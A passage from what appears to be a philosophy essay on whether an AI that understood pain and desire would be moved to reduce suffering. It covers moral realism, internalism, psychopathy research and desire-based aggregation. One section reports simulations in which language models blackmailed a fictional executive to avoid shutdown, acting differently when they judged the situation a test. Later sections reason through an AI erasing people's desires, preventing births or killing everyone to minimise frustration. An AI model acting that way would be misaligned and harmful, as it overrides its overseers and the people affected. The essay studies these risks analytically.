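Pain looks like the realist's best counterexample, since agony seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies with a dilemma about what pain is. On one definition, a pain is a sensation that the creature having it unreflectively takes as a reason to avoid, lessen or stop it. A grizzly bear can do this without language, by feeling pushed to get away from the sensation. The sensation and the reaction may be impossible to separate in practice, just as Juliet couldn't separate the sight of Romeo's body from her horror at it, but Street thinks we can still distinguish them in theory.

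If the realist rejects the definition, someone can be in pain without any urge to be rid of it, and a whole species might seek out pain as we seek out massages. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg whose medication stops the sensation from bothering him, and who then takes a miracle drug that makes him enjoy it. He counts losing the sensation as a small reason not to let his leg heal, but he lets it heal because he needs to walk. The realist has to say that the patient is making a mistake, and that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. That seems no more plausible than telling a patient with asymbolia, who laughs at a pinprick, that the pinprick is bad for him.

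A realist who accepts this consequence has another problem. If people could have enjoyed these sensations, evolution explains why hardly anyone does, since creatures that enjoyed breaking their bones would have had few descendants. The realist still has to explain why the sensations we evolved to hate happen to be the ones that are bad whether we hate them or not.

If the realist instead accepts the definition, a sensation is a pain only if the creature reacts against it. The badness of pain then depends on the sufferer's evaluative attitude after all.

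Street's position is thus close to the desire view, since she concludes that the sufferer's attitude is at least part of what makes the sensation bad. But this is awkward for an optimist who relies on both the desire view and moral realism, because if value comes from the attitudes of those who do the valuing, an AI with very different attitudes may have very different reasons. In Street's example of such a theory, your reasons depend on which of your judgements about value would survive scrutiny in light of the rest. A machine that valued only paperclips could scrutinise its values at length and find no reason to care about pain.

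Street's dilemma concerns only whether pain gives the sufferer a reason to stop it. She considers this the hardest case for her to win, and thinks that if realism fails here, it will also fail for the claim that pain gives other people reasons. That doesn't obviously follow, because the woman's attitude may make her migraine bad, and its badness may then give everyone else a reason, whatever their own attitudes are. Street allows something similar when she explains what realists believe. Whether Hitler was morally depraved depends partly on what he valued, but a realist can say that, given those values, he was depraved regardless of what anyone thinks. An optimist could likewise say that, given the woman's aversion, her migraine is bad regardless of what anyone else thinks, including the AI.

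### Did realists ever deny it?

Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that Street's dilemma targets a position nobody holds. He thinks she conflates four states: disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to escape it, believing that you have a reason to escape it, and believing that it is bad. Animals that can't think in concepts can be in pain but can't have these beliefs, so pain doesn't require them. Pain may well require the dislike or the urge, but realists never claimed that its badness was independent of those. Nagel says that we feel involuntary desire or aversion towards our pleasures and pains, and Parfit had traced the painfulness of sensations to our dislikes before Street's paper appeared.

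Skarsaune prefers to define realism as the view that truths about value are independent of our *beliefs and judgements*. On this definition, a realist about pain thinks that people are mistaken if they are in pain and judge that it isn't bad, perhaps with a few exceptions. The realist can also accept that there would be no pain if the person didn't dislike anything.

Skarsaune also explains Street's coincidence. Evolution made injury and hunger painful because creatures that suffered from them took more care to avoid them. We then came to believe that what hurts us is bad. If pain is usually bad for whoever has it, evolution produced both the bad states and our true beliefs about them, and we didn't need a special ability to detect value. Skarsaune assumes that pain is usually bad, but he points out that if it isn't, we are also wrong to think we have reason to take aspirin for a headache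 or to avoid hitting ourselves with hammers. Most of our beliefs about value would then be false, whatever philosophers said about evolution.

This is a good answer to the charge that realists must be sceptics. It explains why creatures like us might be right about pain, but an AI that feels nothing didn't form its beliefs this way. Nothing hurts it, so it couldn't have learned what is bad from its own dislikes. It could still be right if it learned from people who were right, as a person who has never tasted wine can learn from experts which vintages are good.

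### The realism that the optimist needs

Moral realism can therefore be stricter or looser, and the convergence argument doesn't need it to be as strict as Street's definition. The optimist can leave open whether the migraine would be bad if the woman didn't mind it, because she does mind it. But Skarsaune's realism about pain is too weak for the argument. The assumption he defends concerns only what is bad *for the sufferer*, and he separates it from the claim that everyone has a reason to prevent pain. An AI could accept all of it and still see no reason of its own to prevent the woman's migraine.

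For the optimist to be right, the AI must have a reason to stop the woman's migraine whatever the AI itself wants or values. That reason can depend entirely on the woman's attitudes.

| | On the view Street uses as an illustration | On Skarsaune's realism about pain | What the optimist needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the migraine bad for her? | Yes, because of her own attitudes | Yes, whatever anyone judges | Yes |
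| Does the AI have a reason to stop it? | Only if one follows from the AI's own values | Left open | Yes, whatever the AI values |

### Believing that you ought to, and wanting to

Suppose the AI knows it has such a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether that belief could move it to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the dominant view is still the Humean one, named after David Hume, that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. For example, you can believe that an antibiotic will cure an infection and have no inclination to take it, unless you also want to get better. Humeans often explain this by saying that a belief is supposed to fit the world, so you should change it if the world turns out to be different, whereas a desire is for changing the world, so you can reasonably keep it when the world doesn't match. On this view,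 an AI could believe that the migraine ought to stop without being at all motivated to stop it.

Anti-Humeans such as Nagel and Scanlon think a moral belief can move people by itself or by producing a new desire. They point out that people who resist temptation usually say they did so because it was right, without mentioning any desire. Humeans reply that people are unreliable about their own motives.

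Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis would be easier to defend if Hume were right that beliefs alone can't motivate, but it doesn't depend on that claim. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI might have stronger desires that override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. So Bostrom can accept moral realism and still hold the thesis.

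The convergence argument relies on internalism, the view that motivation is part of any sincere moral judgement. Externalists believe that the motivation comes from something else, such as a wish to be a good person, so someone could sincerely make the judgement without being motivated.

Michael Smith's best-known argument for internalism, which the Encyclopedia reports, is about people who change their minds. Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson persuades her that it is permissible, and we expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can easily explain why her motivation follows her judgement. Externalists seem to have to assume that Jones has a general desire to do whatever is right, which Smith thinks would make her morality a kind of fetish. He thinks good people care directly about their friends and about justice, and not just about doing the right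 thing. Externalists answer that a person can care about both, and that a desire to do what is right may lead someone to care directly about another person's needs.

Such a fetish might be very welcome in a machine. If engineers could make an AI want to do whatever is right, and it was good at finding out what that was, the convergence argument would work even if externalism were true. But it would work because the engineers had given the AI that desire, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

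Internalism seems more promising for the optimist, because it seems to imply that an AI's moral judgements would motivate it without any engineering. Dung thinks this is a misunderstanding. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and it doesn't predict what a machine will do after learning moral philosophy. Internalists hold that an amoralist, who says the right things but is unmoved by them, isn't really making moral judgements. Dung finds it "not comforting" that they would conclude the same about an AI that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

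Internalists claim that the judgement "I ought to do this" motivates. The AI's judgements that the migraine frustrates a desire and that it is bad for her are of a different kind. You can believe that losing a chess game was bad for your opponent and still be delighted that they lost. So internalism applies only to the AI's knowledge of what it ought to do, which is the knowledge the desire view does least to provide.

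Even if internalism is true, the motivation might be weak. Internalists now allow that other desires can outweigh moral motivation, so an AI might be moved slightly by the migraine and much more by paperclips. Plato, as J. L. Mackie read him, thought that anyone who truly saw what is good would pursue it in spite of every other inclination, but contemporary philosophers have universally abandoned this idea, according to the Encyclopedia.

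Bernard Williams's account of how reasons relate to motivation is worse for the optimist. He held that you have a reason to do something only if you could come to be motivated to do it, starting from what already moves you. On this view, no agent can have a reason to help and be unable to care. But that is because a machine has no reason to help if nothing in its make-up could lead it to care.

### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

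In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith keeps the link with motivation without letting each agent's starting point determine its reasons. He proposes that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs, knowing everything relevant and having made your desires as coherent as possible. If you believe you would want something under those conditions but don't want it now, you are incoherent by your own standards. Smith also claims that all fully rational agents would end up wanting the same things in the same circumstances. If that is true, and one of those things is that others should not suffer, a machine that became fully rational would care about the migraine, however it started out.

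Smith's main evidence for this is that people who argue carefully about morality tend to move toward agreement. But people start with similar bodies, similar upbringings and many of the same desires. We would need to know whether those who start out very different would also move toward agreement.

Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is a useful test because he seems to have all the relevant facts. Street defends people like him, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. She doesn't think they exist, but she argues that if we imagine one in enough detail, he stops looking irrational. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her argument and replies to it.

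In one version of the case, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he is horrified to find himself in hospital. Street compares this to a war between stages of the same person. It is as if somebody else took over his body once a week, and the man on Monday may simply be treating that person badly.

In the version Street finds easier to defend, the man, whom the post calls Indy, stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Because of a strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain once every seven days, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. He feels the pain, but it doesn't distress him, so it makes perfect sense for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

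The post objects that Indy has an ordinary preference for having pain when it won't make him suffer. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell when it was Tuesday because he would stop minding pain. To find out whether he is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, we should offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, and make sure that the Tuesday suffering would feel as bad as on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

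The objection works against Indy, who isn't much like Parfit's original character. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Parfit's character cares about his pain in the normal way *during* every Tuesday. But the verdict on the man who chooses Tuesday is only an intuition, as the post acknowledges. A defender of Street could ask what mistake this man is making, since he has all the facts and his preferences don't contradict each other.

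Even if rationality requires the man to change, it may not require a paperclip machine to. He cares about his pain on six days of the week but can't say what makes the seventh different. The machine doesn't care about anyone's suffering on any day, so we can't accuse it of treating similar cases differently. Appeals to coherence might work better on an AI that shared most of our concerns but had a few strange gaps, such as one that cared about the pain of dogs but not of pigs.

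Street also discusses Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who is ideally coherent and whose only aim is to make other people suffer. If he accepted the desire view, he would understand exactly what is bad about suffering for his victims, and he would use this knowledge to choose his methods.

### People who seem to know and not care

The coherent Caligula is fictional, but some real people seem to understand morality and be unmoved by it. Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a set of traits that includes charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. Many have thought that psychopathic people lack moral knowledge, but others think that they have it and don't care.

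In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas in which he could harm someone for a greater benefit. He would do this either from a distance, for example by flipping a switch to send a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five, or with his own hands, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted the harm more often when it was done from a distance, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups (P = 0.81). The groups also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

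The psychopathic men did differ in a separate stress test, which significantly raised cortisol in the other two groups but not in them. Cima and colleagues conclude that normal emotions aren't necessary for judging such dilemmas, and that psychopaths know what is right but don't care.

The claim that psychopaths "don't care" goes beyond the evidence, because none of the tests measured caring. The men's crimes don't show a lack of caring either, since 29 percent of the psychopathic offenders had committed murder, compared with 35 percent of the others. With only 14 psychopathic men, the study could also easily have missed a real difference. In four of the dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups.

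*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and unusual choices in such dilemmas, and of 0.10 between psychopathy and less developed moral reasoning. Both correlations are small. Even the larger one means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in people's choices. The unusual choice was to harm one person to save several, which many utilitarians would recommend, so it wasn't necessarily a bad one. Marshall and colleagues see at best modest support for the idea that psychopathic people fail to understand moral principles.

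These results are a problem for Railton's suggestion that intelligence and moral sensitivity develop together, at least if he means sensitivity that shows in how people act. But some more specific tests do find gaps in psychopathic people's understanding. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits affected judgements about frightening people but had little effect on judgements about physically hurting them. The researchers think the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress.

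Another test asks people to separate moral rules from mere conventions. Hitting a waiter is wrong whatever the restaurant's policy, but going to dinner in pyjamas is wrong only where people object. Early studies found that psychopaths were bad at telling the two apart. In a later study by Aharoni and colleagues, psychopathy as a whole didn't predict who would do badly. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the researchers had made the task easier by telling people that half the cases belonged in each category. Intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in the answers, perhaps because clever people can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words. The emotional traits of psychopathy, considered separately, did predict worse results.

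A language model is very good at picking up patterns in how people use words, so it would probably do well on this test even if nothing mattered to it. Asking it to sort rules is therefore a poor way to find out what it cares about.

Researchers have also tried to directly separate knowing from caring. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) compared what French students judged acceptable with what they said they would do. Students with more psychopathic traits differed only in what they said they would do. That fits the idea that people can have moral knowledge without the matching motivation, but the Dutch study also asked the men what they would do and found no difference. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some Americans whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society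 would. It suggests that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of other people's.

So psychopathic people are probably imperfect examples of knowing without caring, but they do show that moral understanding can remain largely intact in people with little empathy. They are also conscious and know from experience what pain is like. If some of them are still indifferent to the pain of others, feeling is not enough to produce concern. An AI that did feel pain might be indifferent too, so the optimist loses less than it seemed by replacing hedonism with the desire view.

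### The executive's secret

AI systems provide more direct evidence that an agent can use knowledge of someone's desires against them. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes simulations in which language models managed a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair he wanted to keep secret. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

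To blackmail someone, you need some idea of what they want. The models inferred from a few emails that the executive badly wanted secrecy, which is the sort of inference the desire-based reply requires. They then used that desire to pressure him.

Anthropic designed the situation to leave the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so we can't infer from the rates how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. The models may also have been playing the part that the story seemed to call for. But when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55 percent of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test, which is hard to explain if it was only playing along. These models date from the first half of 2025, and further training can change such behaviour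 considerably.

Training can also make models much more responsive to what people want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers at OpenAI asked people to rank a model's answers, then trained it to produce answers that would rank highly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 had almost certainly learned more about people and what they want, but it was less helpful because nobody had trained it to act on that knowledge.

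We can't infer that the smaller model cared about anyone, because the researchers rewarded it for pleasing the people who ranked its answers. A salesman can attend closely to a customer's wishes without wishing the customer well. The difference may not matter to someone with a migraine as long as they get their tablets, but it would matter if the model found a way to get high rankings without helping.

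Neither experiment involved a superintelligence. The simulations can't rule out that the blackmailing models didn't really understand what exposure would mean to the executive, and that a much better mind would understand it and relent. But anyone who argues this needs a way to tell whether a system has understood, other than by seeing whether it relents. Otherwise every machine that ignores suffering will count as one that hasn't understood it yet, and the claim that understanding leads to concern won't help us predict what a superintelligence would do.

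## Would an AI that accepted the desire view reduce suffering?

Even if the optimist is right about the first five steps, and the AI is moved to do something about the woman's frustration, it might not reduce suffering. She wants the migraine to stop, but an AI could reduce frustration without giving anyone what they want. It may also have strong desires of its own to consider.

### Four ways to get to zero

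To help more than one being, the AI needs a way to add up frustrations. Heathwood (2015), in *Desire-Fulfilment theory*, says that most or all desire theorists think it is worse to frustrate a stronger desire. A simple measure therefore multiplies the strength of each desire, s, by the degree to which it goes unmet, u, and adds up the results:

F = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + s₃u₃ + …

Here u runs from 0 for a fully satisfied desire to 1 for a wholly unsatisfied one. Behaviour alone doesn't put different beings' desires on a common scale, but let's assume the AI has found one. The AI has three beings to look after. The woman wants her migraine to stop. A novelist wants the only copy of her manuscript to be safe, but she has left it on a train and hasn't noticed. A mink on a fur farm wants to swim every day but can reach water only two days in five.

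| | Strength | Unmet | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman with the migraine | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| The novelist | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| The mink | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Total | | | 17 |

The AI could satisfy the desires by finding a drug that works, sending someone to fetch the manuscript and opening the pool every day. The total would then fall to 0.

The AI could also bring the total to 0 by changing the desires. It could alter the woman's brain so that she no longer minds the migraine, make the novelist lose interest in her book, and do something similar to the mink.

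A slower method is to prevent new beings that have desires from coming into existence. This doesn't help the three, but once they and everyone else have died, the total stays at 0.

Finally, the AI could painlessly kill all existing beings that have desires in their sleep. Nobody would be left to want anything, so there would be no frustrated desires.

The formula doesn't favour satisfying desires over the other three methods, which in practice would often lower the total further. If a cleaner has already burned the manuscript, the AI can't get below 6 by satisfying desires, but it can still reach 0 by the other methods. People whose desires are satisfied also soon want something else, so only an empty world is sure to remain at 0. Adding up realised aversions instead of frustrated desires wouldn't change this, because the dead aren't averse to anything.

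The natural objection is that people want to live. Suppose the woman and the novelist each want this with strength 10, and the mink has no thoughts about its future. If desires still count after the people who had them have died, killing all three frustrates two desires to live and leaves the manuscript on the train, for a total of 26, which is worse than 17. But Heathwood notes that desire theorists disagree about whether it matters how long a person has a desire. If the 17 counts again every day and the 26 counts only once, killing them leads to less total frustration after two days. To avoid this, the theorist has to count the desire to live again for each day the person would have gone on having it. That still wouldn't protect the mink, which has no desire to live.

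### Is a satisfied desire better than no desire?

Most people would say that the formula should also count satisfied desires. If satisfying a desire is good in itself, the AI should maximize satisfaction minus frustration. An empty world then scores 0, while a world where the three beings get everything they want scores 8 + 6 + 5 = 19.

This makes preventing new desirers less attractive but changing desires more attractive. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers could give an artificial mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. An AI could give the same preference to the woman, the novelist and the mink. At the start, the mink's occasional swims are worth +2 and the frustrations −17, so the balance is −15. If the AI makes all three want there to be at least fourteen stars,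 each with strength 20, the balance rises to +45. Satisfying all their original desires would only have raised it to +19. If the AI has time for just one of these projects, on this view it should add the preference about stars, even though the woman will still have her migraine. The balance would be higher still if it replaced all three with minds that want nothing except stars.

Parfit had a similar example, in which he offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he will always supply one. If what matters is the sum of your satisfied desires, you should accept. Heathwood describes an alternative on which the best life is the one the person most wants to lead. Most people don't want to lead an addict's life, so the injection would not benefit them. But this alternative doesn't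 rule out the injections if an AI can also change what people want their lives to be like.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige rejects the assumption that makes the stars and the drug look worthwhile. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences", he writes in a passage quoted on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* page. His view that a satisfied desire only avoids a frustration is roughly the reverse of Kagan's suspicion that a frustrated desire is only a missing benefit.

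Antifrustrationism takes us back to the original formula. The desire for fourteen stars adds nothing, the woman's migraine still contributes 8, and the AI has no reason to prefer astronomy to medicine. But the view has some very unattractive consequences:

- Someone who lives happily for ninety years, gets everything she wants and once misses a bus would have been slightly better off never existing.
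- A life of five minutes that contains one small frustration is as good as a life of ninety years that contains the same frustration and a great deal of joy.
- No world could be better than an empty one.

Antifrustrationists can accept the last of these and still deny that anyone should empty the world. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that a view can hold that creating satisfied preferences adds nothing, but that thwarting preferences people already have is bad. Most people alive today want to go on living, and many want children and grandchildren.

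This is a good reply to someone who thinks that antifrustrationism recommends murder. It is less reassuring about an AI that considers the next several centuries. If people keep having children, every future generation will have frustrated desires, and one generation's wish for descendants has to be weighed against all of them. With enough future generations, those desires outweigh the wish. An AI that reasoned this way might give everyone now alive everything they wanted except descendants.

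### Changing what people want

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what someone can get. The fox in the fable has one if he really doesn't want the grapes he can't reach. Someone who has always been poor may likewise stop wanting things they have never been able to have, and an AI that looked only at frustrated desires would then do less for them than for a millionaire whose new yacht is delivered late.

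However, it isn't always wrong to change a desire. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes a teenager called Ann who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents might reasonably try to interest her in painting or punk music instead. Later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both, so a friend who wanted them both to be satisfied would have to change one of their minds.

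But Zinke then imagines a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all your unsatisfied desires and makes you want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, you will want it to be even. A theory on which only the amount of satisfaction matters implies that we should all be plugged into the machine. You might strongly want your desires left unchanged, but Zinke replies that the machine would change that desire first.

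She considers a rule against this, under which the AI would satisfy people's actual desires where possible and change them only when it can't satisfy them. The rule fits the cases of Ann and the machine, but she doubts that anyone who values only satisfied preferences could justify it. The natural justification is that people should shape their own desires, which makes autonomy valuable in addition to satisfaction. The rule is also harsher than it looks. Once the cleaner has burned the manuscript, the rule would require the AI to make the novelist stop caring about her book.

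Many desire theorists count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought about them calmly and without mistakes. This requirement helps with poverty, since people who knew what they were missing might want more. It doesn't help with the woman whose brain the AI has altered, because she knows everything about her migraine, has thought about it calmly, and doesn't mind it.

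So perhaps the AI should ignore desires that result from manipulation. But manipulation is hard to define. Parents and advertisers shape what people want, and so does morphine when it makes a patient stop minding a pain. A patient who asks for morphine is not a victim, though, so a better test may be whether the person wants the change before it happens.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* develops this idea using an example from Richard Arneson. A man loves his wife Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of them and spend the rest of his life happily reading about science, with more of his desires satisfied than before. The essay argues that if he doesn't want to take the pill, taking it would be worse for him, however contented he would be afterwards. If he never takes it, the contented reader never exists, so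 nobody's wishes have been neglected. The essay favours what it calls preference-affecting views, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but neutral to create satisfied ones. On these views, the desires that the machine deletes can still count against deleting them, even after they are gone.

The table compares three versions of the desire view. In the first two, a desire stops counting once nobody has it.

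| | Satisfy desires | Change them | Prevent new desirers | Remove existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifrustrationism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction minus frustration | Yes | Yes, and add easy ones | Only if they would be more frustrated than satisfied | Yes, if better-satisfied beings replace them |
| Preference-affecting view | Yes | Only if they want the change | Yes, unless existing people mind too much | Not if they want to live |

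The preference-affecting view is the safest for the woman with the migraine, but it has gaps. It protects the desires people have now, even when those desires are modest because people have given up hope. It also permits designing a new kind of servant that wants only to serve, as long as that desire is satisfied.

Hedonists face much the same problem, because painless death ends pain as well as desire. An AI that wanted only to minimise pain could cure the migraine, remove the woman's ability to feel pain, stop people from having children or kill everyone in their sleep. If it also counted pleasure, it would have a reason to replace human beings with creatures that enjoyed themselves more. A hedonist also can't treat someone's wish to live as a direct objection to her death, only the pleasure she will miss.

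### When the AI wants something too

These calculations leave out the AI's own desires. Shulman and Bostrom think it is clear that digital minds could have preferences, conscious or not, if preferences are just what we refer to when we explain goal-directed behaviour. An AI that tried to reduce everyone's frustration would then have to include its own.

The AI might want to make paperclips, with strength 100. It needs steel and electricity, and it could get them by dismantling the hospital, the railway and the mink's pool. If it does, the three beings get nothing they want, and their frustration comes to 8 + 6 + 5 = 19. If it helps them and makes no paperclips, its own frustration is 100. So a completely impartial AI that has accepted every step of the optimist's argument should make paperclips.

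The AI could avoid the conflict by deleting its own desire for paperclips, which would leave it free to help everyone and bring the total to zero. But a rule that protects the woman from unwanted changes to her desires also protects the AI. The AI might agree to the change out of concern for the others, but it also wants there to be paperclips, and it knows there will be fewer if it stops wanting them.

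The numbers also depend on how much the AI has to give up. If it could look after all three beings with 0.01 percent of its resources, and losing these would frustrate its desire by the same proportion, the frustration would be 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, far less than 19. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise of this kind between humans and "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Simple utilitarianism implies that we should give such beings everything and let humanity die out once we are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving them 99.99 percent and keeping 0.01 percent for humans. This would be almost as good for a utilitarian, and they think ordinary people might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because advanced AI would create enormous wealth.

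They defend the compromise as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict, so an AI that only added up frustration would not arrive at it. If its desire for paperclips had strength 1,000,000, 0.01 percent of its resources would be worth 100 to it. This is more than the 19 at stake for the others, so it would take those resources as well.

A single mind with one enormous desire may not be possible. Shulman and Bostrom say that superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of than easily satisfied ones, because the strength of preferences is hard to compare between minds. But software is easy to copy, and the desires of a hundred AIs that each want paperclips with strength 1 add up to the same 100. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper doesn't distinguish one being that outweighs us from many beings that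 do so collectively. The distinction doesn't change the total frustration, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to prevent it.

### Can the optimist discount the paperclips?

#### Counting only desires about one's own experience

The restriction that Korsgaard found in Nagel, that only desires for experiences count, would solve the problem quickly. Paperclips are not experiences, so the AI's desire for them would count for nothing. The woman's desire would still count for 8, and the mink's for 5 if it wants the experience of swimming. But the novelist's desire for a safe manuscript would also count for nothing, because a safe manuscript is not an experience either.

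Shulman has argued that desires about the outside world should count. People care about how their children are doing and about being remembered after they die, and he thinks these concerns matter in addition to the experiences people enjoy. He thinks that if there is nothing magical about consciousness, counting only desires about one's own mental states looks arbitrary. He also expects many artificial minds to care mostly about things outside themselves. A rule that ignored those things might ignore nearly everything such minds wanted.

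This is persuasive about the novelist and an artificial mind that resembled her, but less so about a short program that "wants" to print prime numbers. We seem to have no more duty to that program than to the robot that wanted a number to stay even. If a virus made a trillion copies of the program, they wouldn't have a claim on the world's computers. Anyone who agrees with Shulman therefore needs another way to exclude such programs from the total, perhaps by requiring more complicated minds.

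#### Limiting each being's weight

The optimist could also cap how much any one being can contribute to the total. With a cap of 10, the AI's frustration counts for at most 10 and the other three still add up to 19, so the AI should help them. But a second paperclip AI would raise the total on the AIs' side to 20, which outweighs the 19. The optimist could make copies share a single cap, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. But two AIs that had developed separately could fairly object to sharing one.

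Economists and philosophers have also proposed ways to rescale each agent's preferences so that all agents have the same expected influence. Shulman and Bostrom find three faults in this approach. A digital thermostat might get as much weight as a person. The method ignores emotion, which we normally consider when we judge how much somebody wants something. And powerful agents may see no reason to accept the arrangement, since they get no more weight than weak ones. Setting the weights by bargaining power would fix the last fault, but it would disadvantage anyone who has nothing to bargain with, such as the mink.

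#### Counting only felt desires

The optimist could instead exclude desires that involve no feeling. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, counts only attitudinal desires. If these have to be felt, an AI that feels nothing can ignore its own desire for paperclips and do as the other three wish. The novelist's desire counts too, because she feels strongly about her book even though she doesn't feel its loss.

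The table shows what the AI should do under each rule if it has to choose between making paperclips and helping the others.

| | Weight of the three beings' desires | Weight of the AI's desire | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every desire | 19 | 100 | Make paperclips |
| Count only desires about one's own experience | 13 | 0 | Help the woman and the mink |
| Cap each being at 10 | 19 | 10 | Help all three, unless there is a second paperclip AI |
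| Count only felt desires | 19 | 0 | Help all three |

Excluding unfelt desires gives the best result here, but it is an odd rule for this optimist to need, because the desire view was meant to spare the AI from having to understand feelings. Under this rule, the AI must treat feelings as decisive and disregard its own desires, the only ones it knows firsthand. If Mogensen is right that unfelt emotions may matter, the rule might also be unjust to the AI. And it gives no protection against an artificial mind that has a strong, felt desire for paperclips.

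### What would a hedonist AI do instead?

Hedonism needs no special rule to exclude the paperclips. Suppose the migraine has an unpleasantness of 6 and the mink's days without water add 2. The novelist, who hasn't yet looked in her bag, adds 0, and so does an AI that feels nothing. A hedonist AI would cure the migraine and open the pool, but would have no reason to make a paperclip for its own sake.

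The hedonist AI would also foresee that the novelist would be very upset. It could fetch the manuscript or make her forget that she ever wrote a book, and if she would be equally happy either way, it would do whichever was easier. An AI that counted felt desires and respected the ones people already have would fetch the manuscript. If the cleaner had burned it, this AI would regard the fire as bad for her even if she died without finding out, while the hedonist AI would object only to any distress she felt.

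The two AIs would differ most if no drug worked on the migraine. A hedonist AI that counted only pain would have a reason to let the woman die in her sleep. The desire-based AI would first have to find out whether she would rather live with the pain.
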